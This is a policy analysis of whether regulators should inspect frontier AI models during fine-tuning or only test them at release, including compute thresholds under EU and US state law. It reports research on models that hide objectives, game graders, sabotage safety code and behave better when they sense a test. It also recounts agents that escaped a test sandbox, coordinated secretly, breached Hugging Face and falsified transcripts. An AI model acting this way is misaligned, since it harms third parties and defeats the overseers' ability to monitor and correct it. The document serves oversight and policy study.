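### Relying on existing law and competition

The least restrictive version of this view adds no new tests or regulators. Fraud and hacking are already illegal, whether or not the criminal uses a chatbot. A developer whose model gives dangerous advice or leaks customers' data can lose business to rivals and may face a lawsuit. The developer also knows its model better than any official does, and supporters argue it should be free to experiment without applying for a licence.

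Parts of American policy follow this reasoning. Executive Order 14409 tells the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing existing criminal laws against people who use AI to break into computers. According to AI Central, the order and other measures from the same period regulate the use of AI and "leave how AI is built to the builders". For example, the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of models, but let them regulate deployment. Neither policy relies on the market alone, since the order provides for a government review and the draft would have required audits.

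Supporters of the market can fairly point out that rules on use may be more burdensome than rules on developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a 2025 Texas bill that would have required businesses to write risk plans and impact assessments when AI affected important decisions such as hiring. As they read the bill, a small firm might have needed both just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the ad.

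Competition works best when customers can recognise a bad product. A company will soon notice if its coding assistant writes broken programs, but probably not if the assistant behaves well only while someone is checking. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that regulation at the point of use is poorly suited to deception and misalignment, because the danger is already in the model and users are unlikely to find it.

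The victims of a disaster may also not be customers, and the damage may be more than the developer could pay. A company worth $500 billion that causes $5 trillion of damage can pay at most about a tenth of it from its own value, so the threat of lawsuits would give it too weak a reason to be careful. Existing law and competition can handle many everyday harms, but they protect poorly against rare and enormous ones.

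### Internal use before release

The Hugging Face incident in July showed that none of these proposals adequately addresses what a company does with a model before anyone else gets it. In a statement from Rep. Trahan's office, Congresswoman Houchin cited an escape from a developer's testing environment when she backed the FRONTIER Act. The coalition complained in the letter ARI published in September that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models.

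A company can also use a capable model to build the next one, so internal use may have consequences well beyond the model itself. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported on a plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation that would make companies disclose this work. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how AI systems research and develop later models on their own. Under both measures, officials would learn more about internal use without making a company test a model first.

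Supporters of release testing could move the test forward by treating the first internal use as a release, as the SAFE AI Act would. But a week later, the company may replace the checkpoint that officials tested. If officials tested only the first checkpoint, later ones would go unchecked, but testing every replacement would amount to inspecting the training run. A workable rule might require another test only after a large rise in the model's scores. OpenAI's blueprint suggests something similar for updates to public models, with thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation.

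For internal use, OpenAI proposed separate, periodic assessments by outside organisations that CAISI would certify. The assessors would examine internal deployments of highly capable models and the company's monitoring and security. In the blueprint, OpenAI accepts that evaluations triggered by deployment may not give governments enough information about how models develop. That is a large concession from a company that wants to keep release decisions for itself, but the proposal would not give anyone the power to stop a risky internal use.

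Those who would regulate the company have a more natural answer, because their rules apply whether or not a model is released. A bank supervisor can ask about a trading system that customers never see, and an AI regulator could ask about a coding agent that only staff use. Audits may still be too infrequent, though. Under the yearly audit in the July FRONTIER Act, a company could complete four twelve-week fine-tuning runs between audits.

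The market gives a company good reason to control a model on its own computers when the damage would stay inside the company, since it would be the first to suffer from sabotage. That reason doesn't cover damage to others, such as in July, when the models broke into somebody else's systems.

The most defensible version of the view would therefore require a test before anyone, including the company's own staff, relies on a model, and would leave the rest of the training to the developer. Even that rule might not have prevented the July incident, because the models escaped during an internal test.

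## Does access during fine-tuning reveal risks that final tests miss?

Fine-tuning gives inspectors far more of a model's behaviour to examine than any test does. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 attempts, 1,000 tests have only about a 9.5% chance of including it, the same as the sample of 1,000 in the earlier twelve-week example. A reinforcement learning run of 10 million attempts would contain about 1,000 cases. OpenAI found behaviour about this rare in a sample of its internal coding traffic, where reviewers confirmed that in about one conversation in 10,000 the model was reasoning about how someone might be grading or monitoring it.

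To search 10 million transcripts, the developer would use a detector, usually another language model. Imagine an excellent detector that catches every real case and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. It would flag the 1,000 real cases along with about 10,000 harmless ones, so the share of flags that are real would be:

1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 9,999) ≈ 9%

If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each flag, checking them all would take more than 1,800 hours. An inspector who only wants to know whether the behaviour exists can stop much sooner, because a random sample of 30 flags would have about a 94% chance of including a real case. Actual detectors also miss cases, and if one caught only half the real ones, fewer than 5% of its flags would be real.

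The same arithmetic supports those who prefer to test the finished model, because running 30,000 tests instead of 1,000 would raise the chance of seeing the behaviour to about 95%. But more tests won't reveal the behaviour's cause, and they won't help much if the model recognises that it is being tested or if later training has hidden the behaviour.

### An audit with and without training data

Anthropic's 2025 study *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* came close to a controlled comparison. Researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the reward model that scored its answers, and not to reveal that it was doing so. For example, the model learned that recipes containing chocolate scored higher, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. The researchers then asked four teams, who did not know about this training, to find out what was wrong.

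The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, but the fourth team, which had only black-box access, did not.

Four teams are a small sample, and the successful ones had both weights and data, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. The task was also easier than a real inspection might be. The researchers planted the objective partly by training the model on documents that described the scorer's supposed errors, and a team could search for those documents. A tendency that grew from slight pressures across thousands of tasks would leave less obvious evidence in the training data.

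The teams studied a model after its training had ended. They needed records of that training, but nobody had to observe it as it happened. The experiment is therefore better evidence for making companies keep their training data and open it to auditors than for having inspectors present during training.

### Small changes in training with broad effects

Researchers outside the large AI companies found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can, surprisingly, change how it answers questions on other subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not mention them. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, including statements that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on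 a selected set of questions.

Testing the finished model was enough to find this problem, provided the testers asked about more than code. The researchers trained another version to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular phrase, and it gave the disturbing answers only when the phrase was present. Testers who didn't know the phrase would probably pass this version, but someone reading the training data could notice the phrase.

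However, reading the training data might not have revealed the danger. When the researchers used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a security class, the broad misbehaviour did not appear. An inspector would have had trouble predicting from the examples alone that only one set was harmful. Inspectors learn most when they can both read the training data and test the resulting model.

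Anthropic found a similar effect in its own reinforcement learning. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew allowed those cheats. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to show deception and sabotage in tests. When the researchers asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time.

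The model then received ordinary safety training based on chat conversations. It behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A final test would have found the problem if it included agent tasks, but not if it relied on conversation. Company staff needed the training run to see that the broader misbehaviour began when the cheating did, which gave them something to fix. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting greatly reduced the broader misbehaviour, although the model kept cheating.

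The effect doesn't always occur. OpenAI ran some of the same tests on o3 during a part of training when successful reward hacking stayed very rare, and found no misaligned answers.

### Following o3 through reinforcement learning

OpenAI and Apollo Research have studied o3 over the course of its training more closely than anyone has publicly studied most frontier models. In a March 2026 post, OpenAI compared checkpoints from a stretch of reinforcement learning before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of transcripts in which the model said it might be facing such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training had included no alignment tests. The share stayed at zero in tests of ordinary ability.

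The study also tracked a broader habit OpenAI calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about scoring or oversight that is not part of its task. For instance, a model might consider whether hidden tests will run after it submits a program. Metagaming increased in tests of both ability and alignment. Longer reasoning does not explain the rise, because in one test the model's reasoning stayed about the same length while metagaming became much more common.

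OpenAI then compared a late checkpoint with the o3 that it released:

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released model | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log under pressure | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Deliberately scoring badly to avoid restrictions | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not reported | Not reported |

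The first row is the best published example of what a final test can miss. Someone who tested only the released model would have seen almost no sign of metagaming, which had been very common earlier. The released model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned not to write its metagaming down, so the earlier result doesn't prove that it was hiding anything. OpenAI had both versions and all the reasoning but could not yet tell which explanation was right.

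Inspecting the checkpoint would have given false reassurance about deliberate underperformance, since the released model behaved worse. On the impossible coding task, the metagaming rate was almost the same at the checkpoint and at release. Of the three tests, only the log test revealed a warning sign that had largely disappeared by release.

The researchers also needed extensive manual review of the model's raw reasoning to notice that, late in training, it used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be overseeing it. An automated search for "test" or "evaluation" would have missed many of these passages.

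### Whose wishes the model follows

A model that tells the truth because its developer wants honesty looks the same as one that tells the truth because honesty scores well. They behave differently only when what the developer wants conflicts with what the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work, rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to create this conflict. The team included staff from Apollo and OpenAI.

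Researchers made two copies of a checkpoint and trained each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding job that could be completed only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. If a model cared only about what its developers wanted, believing that the grader rewarded completion should not make it break the promise more often.

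An early o3 checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Each figure came from about 300 trials. Across 14 coding tests on harmless matters such as programming style, the late checkpoint also followed the grader's supposed preferences more than the early one did, while responses to other people's preferences changed comparatively little.

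Training a model to cheat seems to strengthen this habit. Højmark and colleagues also measured a version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to exploit its tests. It shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

The evidence from o3 covers one training run, and the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. The checkpoints had received no safety training, so the released o3 might not break its promise 87% of the time. The researchers also suspect that their documents made honesty more salient to the model, whichever belief the documents taught.

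A tester could use this method on a finished model but would need to be able to train copies of it, so black-box access would not be enough. The earlier checkpoints were needed only to show that the tendency grew during reinforcement learning. Reading the model's reasoning would not fully replace this method. In the team's targeted tests, the two o3 checkpoints discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to satisfy it in 39–42%, so they sometimes acted this way without mentioning it.

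### When a good test result means little

A model's good behaviour is harder to interpret when the model may know it is being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), Apollo's chief executive, reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that suppressing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert bad behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it. In those experiments, some of the good behaviour depended on the model thinking it was in a test.

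Apollo and OpenAI trained o3 to avoid covert actions such as lying and sabotage, and cut the rate of these actions from 13.0% to 0.4% across 26 tests, according to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). Apollo cautioned that the model's growing ability to recognise the tests made the results harder to interpret. The training may have made o3 more honest, but some of the drop could also have come from o3 recognising that it was being tested.

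*A Science of Scheming*, Apollo Research's list of its results by model, includes a more extreme case from September 2026. GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's output included suspicions of being tested in 41–51% of samples, and Apollo had access to a near-final version for only three days, with the model's reasoning visible on two of them. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

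Discarding the samples in which Astra mentioned a test would not solve the problem, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Longer testing and more realistic scenarios might help, and neither requires access during training. Apollo had a similar doubt in October about Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon. The model misbehaved much less than earlier models, but its evaluation awareness had risen sharply, which made Apollo less confident in the improvement. In one case the model greeted "evaluators reading my chain-of-thought".

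Tests of earlier checkpoints could show whether misbehaviour fell before the model began to recognise tests, which would make the improvement more credible than if both changed together. But an early result can be out of date by release. In May 2025 Apollo, an outside evaluator, found that an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any frontier model Apollo had previously studied. Anthropic could use that finding as a warning, but the released version needed its own test.

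### The version given to the testers

Final tests miss some dangers because the testers have the wrong version of the model, not because finding those dangers requires access during training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI tried to find the worst case before releasing gpt-oss-120b in 2025. OpenAI staff fine-tuned the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, as a determined criminal might. They trained it to use a web browser for biology and to solve security challenges for hacking.

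Even after this training, gpt-oss-120b performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its own threshold for high risk. A conversation with the ordinary version, which refuses dangerous requests, would have revealed much less. The method needs the model's weights and a skilled training team, but not records of the original fine-tuning. Its weakness is that a later team with better methods might raise the model's performance further.

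The UK government's AI Security Institute reached a much more worrying result in December 2026 with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. With safeguards off, both models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every run they completed. The network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models some extra access, so a real company might be harder to break into. To get this result from released models, the institute needed versions without safeguards and a difficult test, but it did not need to see the training.

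After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model broke into computer systems during a hacking exercise. The rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. Testers who received only the customer version could easily conclude that a model would almost never do this, while the company's own staff were running it in a setting where it did.

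Giving outsiders the less restricted version also carries a risk. OpenAI has disclosed separate incidents in which its models reached the public internet during hacking tests run by others, under unusual conditions and with reduced safeguards. In one, the UK institute had allowed internet access and turned off the filters to make the test resemble a real attack.

### METR's look inside four companies

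METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, had looked at unreleased models before the summer's incidents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a four-week pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information, including how they used those models themselves.

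METR concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without people knowing. The work included the three-week trial at Anthropic mentioned earlier. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, an interview about the findings, describes how the evaluator imagined being a malicious Claude and tried to work out how to start such a deployment without being caught.

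METR, an outside evaluator, could not have reached this conclusion by testing public products alone. It needed access to unreleased models and knowledge of how companies monitored their agents. It did not need to observe fine-tuning, because it could judge whether a finished internal model had the means to avoid detection without knowing which training tasks had shaped it.

METR was describing what agents could plausibly do. Within two months of the report, agents at OpenAI had done something close to it.

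### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. The agents were supposed to work separately, without access to the open internet. Instead, they communicated through a shared internal service, reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

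The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. OpenAI never intended to release it, so a release test would never have applied to it. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller role and ran with fewer safeguards than the version customers use.

There had been signs for about two months. OpenAI's technical report on the incident allows a partial reconstruction of who noticed them:

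| Date | What agents did | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | During training runs, tried to get round missing files and internet limits, and began leaving one another notes | OpenAI describes no response from its staff |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the shared service | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | During a hacking test, took control of the shared service | On-call staff investigated an alert but advised that the test could continue |
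| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service | Responders repaired it, but leaders of incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI investigated an alert and linked its models to the Hugging Face attack |

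The test resumed on 7 July, and the agents got out again the next day. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

The May entries are the strongest evidence for inspection during training, because agents showed an early form of the later behaviour in ordinary training tasks well before the breach. But the later entries make it seem less likely that access alone would have been enough. OpenAI's staff had as much access as any inspector could hope for, and some of them saw part of the problem. An inspector whose whole job was to look for such behaviour and raise the alarm might plausibly have done better, but the incident can't prove that.

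### Did training make it worse?

After the breach, OpenAI used models to review the reasoning and actions in millions of transcripts from past training and tests. In the runs that contributed to the incident, various forms of cheating had become more common. In one run, attempts to probe computer systems outside the assigned task had also increased. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported OpenAI's finding that training may have unintentionally reinforced such behaviour.

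One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to access the original, copied it and earned a reward. A final test might reveal that a model tends to do this, but only training records could show that the developer had rewarded the behavior.

The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly steady, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to exchange, rose sharply. An inspector who tracked only the total would have missed this increase.

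OpenAI thinks this training probably made it easier for the agents to improvise their message board. The explanation fits the records, but OpenAI has not reported retraining the same model without those rewards to see whether it would behave differently. The researchers also already knew what sort of behaviour to search for, which inspectors in May would not have known.

A better test could have revealed some of the danger without any training records. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and some of those were probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked. A test with impossible tasks, long working times and a realistic but sealed network might have exposed the behaviour safely. That test would have had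 to take place before OpenAI used the model internally for anything risky, including its hacking tests.

GPT-5.6 Sol is a lesser reason for caution about release tests. On 9 July, while the agents were preparing their attack, Apollo Research listed its assessment of the model, which had found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. Anyone who took this result as a general assurance about how Sol would behave inside OpenAI would have been mistaken. The attack doesn't show that Apollo was wrong, though, because its comparison concerned scheming and Sol was not the main model involved.

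### What outsiders could check afterwards

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI after the incident. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' board and about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack, although agents recognised that it went beyond their assigned tasks.

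OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR, an outside group, thought the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that agents could fool it even on impossible tasks. If METR is right, hiding the answers more securely would do little to stop them.

METR also found that agents falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI reported that it observed attempts to manipulate records of the agents' tool use, but that none of them affected the logs its graders and monitors saw. The two findings may concern different records. Either way, inspectors who rely on transcripts should compare them with logs that the model can't change.

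These findings depended on how much OpenAI shared. After METR noted gaps in its data in its second report, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. The team still missed a small part of the activity, and because the transcripts were so long, it left much of the analysis to AI agents that it said were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, although METR said nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it noted otherwise.

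The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, and METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report. The public therefore has independent evidence about what the agents did in July, but the claim that fine-tuning had rewarded similar behaviour comes from OpenAI's staff.

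## Can regulators define, follow and measure the fine-tuning stage?

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had to decide which training runs to search and what counted as bad behaviour. A law on fine-tuning would require officials to make similar decisions for every frontier developer before anything had gone wrong. They would first have to define fine-tuning.

### Where fine-tuning starts and stops

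Pre-training and fine-tuning rely on the same basic operations, as Pistillo and Villalobos point out, so a developer can move work from one to the other. If a law required companies to file all their fine-tuning data, a company could mix 50,000 example refusals into the last week of pre-training and leave them out of the filing. It might have a good engineering reason for doing so, which would make it hard for officials to prove that it meant to avoid the law.

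The end of the stage is just as hard to define, because a company that retrains its chatbot every month after release can call each round maintenance. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report, warns that AI systems change frequently and that a change can bring new legal duties, for example when someone reuses a low-risk system in a high-risk field.

Regulators would do best to stop making legal duties depend on the fine-tuning stage. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's life as beginning with its large pre-training run, and count everything the developer later does to it, before or after release, as part of the same model. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks throughout the model's life. Under this definition, a developer could not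 avoid these duties by moving refusal training from fine-tuning into pre-training.

The guidelines also support the wider reading of the AI Act, in which some duties apply during development, before a model is released. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate their total computing before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above the Act's threshold for systemic risk, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. Stan (2026) likewise reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

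A rule that covers a model's whole life still has to specify when the model must be tested. The Commission mentions regular intervals and "key decisions", which leaves a company some freedom to choose which decisions count as key. A stricter rule could require tests at events that are harder to redefine, such as every additional 10^25 training operations or the first day that staff use a new checkpoint.

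Regulators could also require a new test when the model's behaviour changes enough. In a study for the Commission's research service, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) considered how to tell when a modified model has become a new one. Regulators could measure the change directly, by comparing the two versions' abilities or individual answers, or estimate it from the computing and data used to modify the model.

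Comparing two versions' individual answers can reveal changes that their scores don't show. Two versions could each get 70 out of 100 questions right but have only 40 correct answers in common. This comparison could still miss a model like the one that gave disturbing answers only when a prompt contained a particular phrase.

### What a compute threshold counts

Compute thresholds avoid part of the boundary problem, because a company can count operations whatever it calls the training. They also let a regulator identify a model before it exists. The Commission suggests this formula:

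operations = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed of each chip × share of peak speed achieved

For example, 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, would perform about 4 × 10^25 operations in 60 days if they ran at 40% of that speed.

Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a base model that took 7 × 10^25 to pre-train. Neither figure alone reaches California's threshold of 10^26, but California counts both, and the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes this a frontier model. New York's amended RAISE Act has nearly the same definition, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

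If the developer spread the fine-tuning evenly over twelve weeks, the total would pass 10^26 at the end of week 9. A developer that planned the whole run would know this from the start, but one that planned a shorter run and extended it because the results were good could come under the law in the middle of fine-tuning.

Counting every operation is stricter than what Pistillo and Villalobos proposed for President Biden's revoked executive order. They would have counted fine-tuning only when it exceeded 15% of the original training compute, because they found a statistically significant performance gain of about 2% once it reached 14.4%. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned with another 1.2 × 10^25 would total 1.02 × 10^26, which exceeds California's threshold. Under the 15% rule, the model would stay below the threshold because its fine-tuning, at only 13% of the original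 compute, would not count.

Deciding which operations belong in the total is harder. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer assessing systemic risk should count the computing used to generate private synthetic training data, including data it threw away. It need not count safety tests, failed experiments, the training of reward models, or the training of "parent" models whose answers the final model learns to imitate, a technique called distillation.

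That last exclusion matters when a developer uses the specialist-model method described earlier. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 5 × 10^24 operations, then makes five specialists from it, using another 2 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning for each. It then uses 10^24 operations to generate the specialists' answers and train the base model to imitate them. The whole project uses 1.6 × 10^25 operations, but the developer need only count 6 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold of 10^25. If it merged the specialists' weights instead, their training would count and the model would exceed the threshold.

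The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. New York's original bill covered any model distilled from a frontier model, but lawmakers removed that clause, as Cooley notes. Pistillo and Villalobos suggested assuming that reusing an existing model can save up to about ten times the computing, which would bring the example back over the EU threshold.

The estimates are rough. The Commission accepts a 30% error margin, so a company that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 operations may have used as many as 1.17 × 10^25. A threshold is good enough for deciding which companies to examine, but a model just below it isn't meaningfully safer than one just above it.

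### The EU's one-third rule

The EU applies a different rule when a downstream developer modifies another company's model. The developer becomes the provider of the modified model, with its own legal duties, if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^25 operations.

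The Commission chose a fraction instead of a fixed number because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. A fixed number would let people change small models almost completely before the rule applied.

Many downstream developers won't know how much computing the original model took to train. If they can't estimate it, and the original model has systemic risk, the threshold falls to a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. In the example, that makes the threshold ten times lower for a company that doesn't know the original figure. The original developer could remove this disadvantage by publishing how much computing it used.

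The rule can also miss large changes split between companies. If one company adds 3 × 10^25 operations to the 10^26-operation model and a second, unconnected company adds another 3 × 10^25, together they have added 60% of the original training compute. Neither counts as a provider under the compute test, because each added less than a third.

A company that passes the threshold for becoming a provider must document only its own changes and the data it used. If the original model has systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and meet the duties for such models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes becoming a provider as exceptional, and the Commission accepts in its guidelines that few modifications may currently qualify.

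The European Commission was still publishing the July 2025 guidelines in August 2026, when its enforcement powers began. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that newer answers from the Commission's AI Office explain how duties may shift depending on how much a model is modified and who has operational control of the result. Control matters most when a customer fine-tunes a model through the original developer's service. The AI Office expects to rely mainly on technical discussions with companies and to use its formal powers when those fail, so borderline cases may not produce public rulings for some time.

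### When computing stops predicting ability

A perfect count of operations would help regulators only if more operations reliably meant a more capable model. Caputo argued in early 2025 that this link was weakening, because developers seemed to be running short of good text and getting less from larger pre-training runs. Caputo used the term "pretraining frontier" for the highest level of general ability that developers could reach by scaling up pre-training alone.

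If that frontier stopped moving, more companies would reach it. The leaders would need fewer of the scarcest chips, so newcomers could buy them more cheaply, and all of the companies would look for other ways to get ahead. Regulators accustomed to watching a few firms with very large computing budgets would have to follow many firms with less predictable methods.

Reinforcement learning has become a major route to new abilities, but pre-training has also kept improving. Reinforcement learning at scale also takes a great deal of computing, and Lambert warns that only the richest groups can keep up, so few companies may remain at the frontier. The amount of computing a company uses is therefore still a useful guide to whether regulators need to watch it. It is a poorer guide to what a particular fine-tuning run will produce, because the scaling laws behind compute thresholds describe pre-training.

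Caputo proposed more transparency, a search for new bottlenecks that regulators could monitor, and more expert staff for regulators. If there were too many companies to follow, officials could follow the few promising methods instead, or group similar models together. They could also require stricter tests based on training data, such as when a model has been specialised with biological data.

Task environments would be a sensible addition to Caputo's list. If officials know that a developer has bought thousands of tasks about breaking into computer networks, they learn more about what its model may soon do than they would from its total computing use. Caputo also acknowledged that a government that can monitor AI closely may abuse that power, and that limits on a scarce input can protect established companies from competition.

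A more basic problem for thresholds is that small additions can have large effects. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed published results for techniques that improve a model after its initial training. They expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain:

gain = C′ ÷ C

For most of the techniques, an unimproved model would need more than 5 times as much training compute as the original to match the improved one, and for some it would need more than 20 times as much. Any fine-tuning the techniques needed typically used less than 1% of the original training compute.

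A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned with another 1% would have used a total of 2.02 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of California's threshold. But if fine-tuning produced a gain of 5, the model would perform on the relevant task like one trained with 10^26 operations.

These estimates are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's experiments and weren't highly confident in any single figure. The gains were also specific to particular tests. OpenAI's fine-tuning of InstructGPT produced a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions but no improvement on many other language tests, which fits the idea that some fine-tuning draws out abilities a model already has.

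The review also came before large-scale reinforcement learning. The later gap between GPT-4o and o3 suggests that post-training can now bring broad gains, but it can't be used to estimate how much a cheap technique improves a model today. Cheap specialised training still exists, as *DEEPRUBRIC* showed.

Some improvements need no further training, so a regulator that tracked every training operation would still miss them. In the 2023 review, putting a few solved examples in the prompt produced a gain of more than 26 on one set of language tests. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute to answer a question can usually replace about 100 times more training compute.

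Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety buffer, with protective measures beginning before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. If regulators thought that a score of 50% on a hacking test was dangerous, and cheap techniques usually added 15 percentage points, they would act at 35%. This is a good approach for familiar techniques, but nobody would know how large the buffer should be for a new kind of training.

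### Changes after approval

A government may approve one version of a model while the public uses another that a different developer has fine-tuned. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that these downstream developers can make a model more dangerous by accident as well as on purpose.

Neither the original developer nor a downstream developer is well placed to manage the risk alone. The downstream developer may know too little about the original model to spot a new danger, and the original developer can't foresee every change that thousands of others might make.

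The EU's one-third rule is unlikely to help, because harmful changes can take far less computing than its threshold. Training *Glasseek*'s web research agent took about 1,800 GPU-hours, or roughly 2.6 × 10^21 operations on chips like those in the earlier example. Even if similar work on a frontier model took 100 times as much, it would use less than 1% of the 3.3 × 10^25 operations needed to make someone the provider of a model originally trained with 10^26 operations.

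Safeguards that survived further training would solve much of this problem, but companies were not using them in late 2025. The Future of Life Institute compared eight companies, seven of which had released the weights of at least one model, and listed no tamper-resistant safeguards for any of the released models. These included the leading models from Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Durable safeguards may still be possible, but a regulator would be unwise to approve an open-weight model on the assumption that its refusals will last.

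Companies that keep the weights and sell fine-tuning as a service have more control, because they can screen a customer's data, test the modified model and withdraw it. The institute's comparison lists safety mitigations for the services based on Anthropic's and Google's models. The insecure-code experiment on OpenAI's service showed that screening has limits.

Williams and colleagues expect governments will need to make original developers reduce the risk from later modifications, for instance by limiting the changes customers can make. They would start with voluntary guidance for everyone and add rules for downstream developers only where they could still raise risk to an unacceptable level. This seems right, because rules for every downstream developer would cover a huge number of harmless projects.

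For open-weight models, the most useful duty would come before release, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Developers could train the model to be as dangerous as they can make it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b, and seek approval based on the result. The approval would then cover many later modifications, at least until someone found a training method that made the model more dangerous.

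### Measuring an unfinished model

Suppose officials have the right checkpoints and the legal power to test them. They may still not know what the scores mean.

An early checkpoint may score badly on a biology test even if it already contains the relevant knowledge, because it hasn't yet learned to answer questions. After a week of training on the expected format, its score could jump from 10% to 50% with hardly any change in its knowledge. To separate gains in knowledge from gains in answering questions, testers would need to give each checkpoint a little extra training or carefully chosen examples, which would make the tests slower and harder to standardise.

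Chance can also make one checkpoint look more capable than another. If one checkpoint solves 50 of 100 hacking tasks and the next solves 58 of another 100, the difference could easily be luck. Testers would need about 300 tasks per checkpoint for a gap of eight percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. At 93 minutes per task, the median for software tasks in Microsoft AI's data, each checkpoint would need 465 hours of running time, although testers can run many tasks at once.

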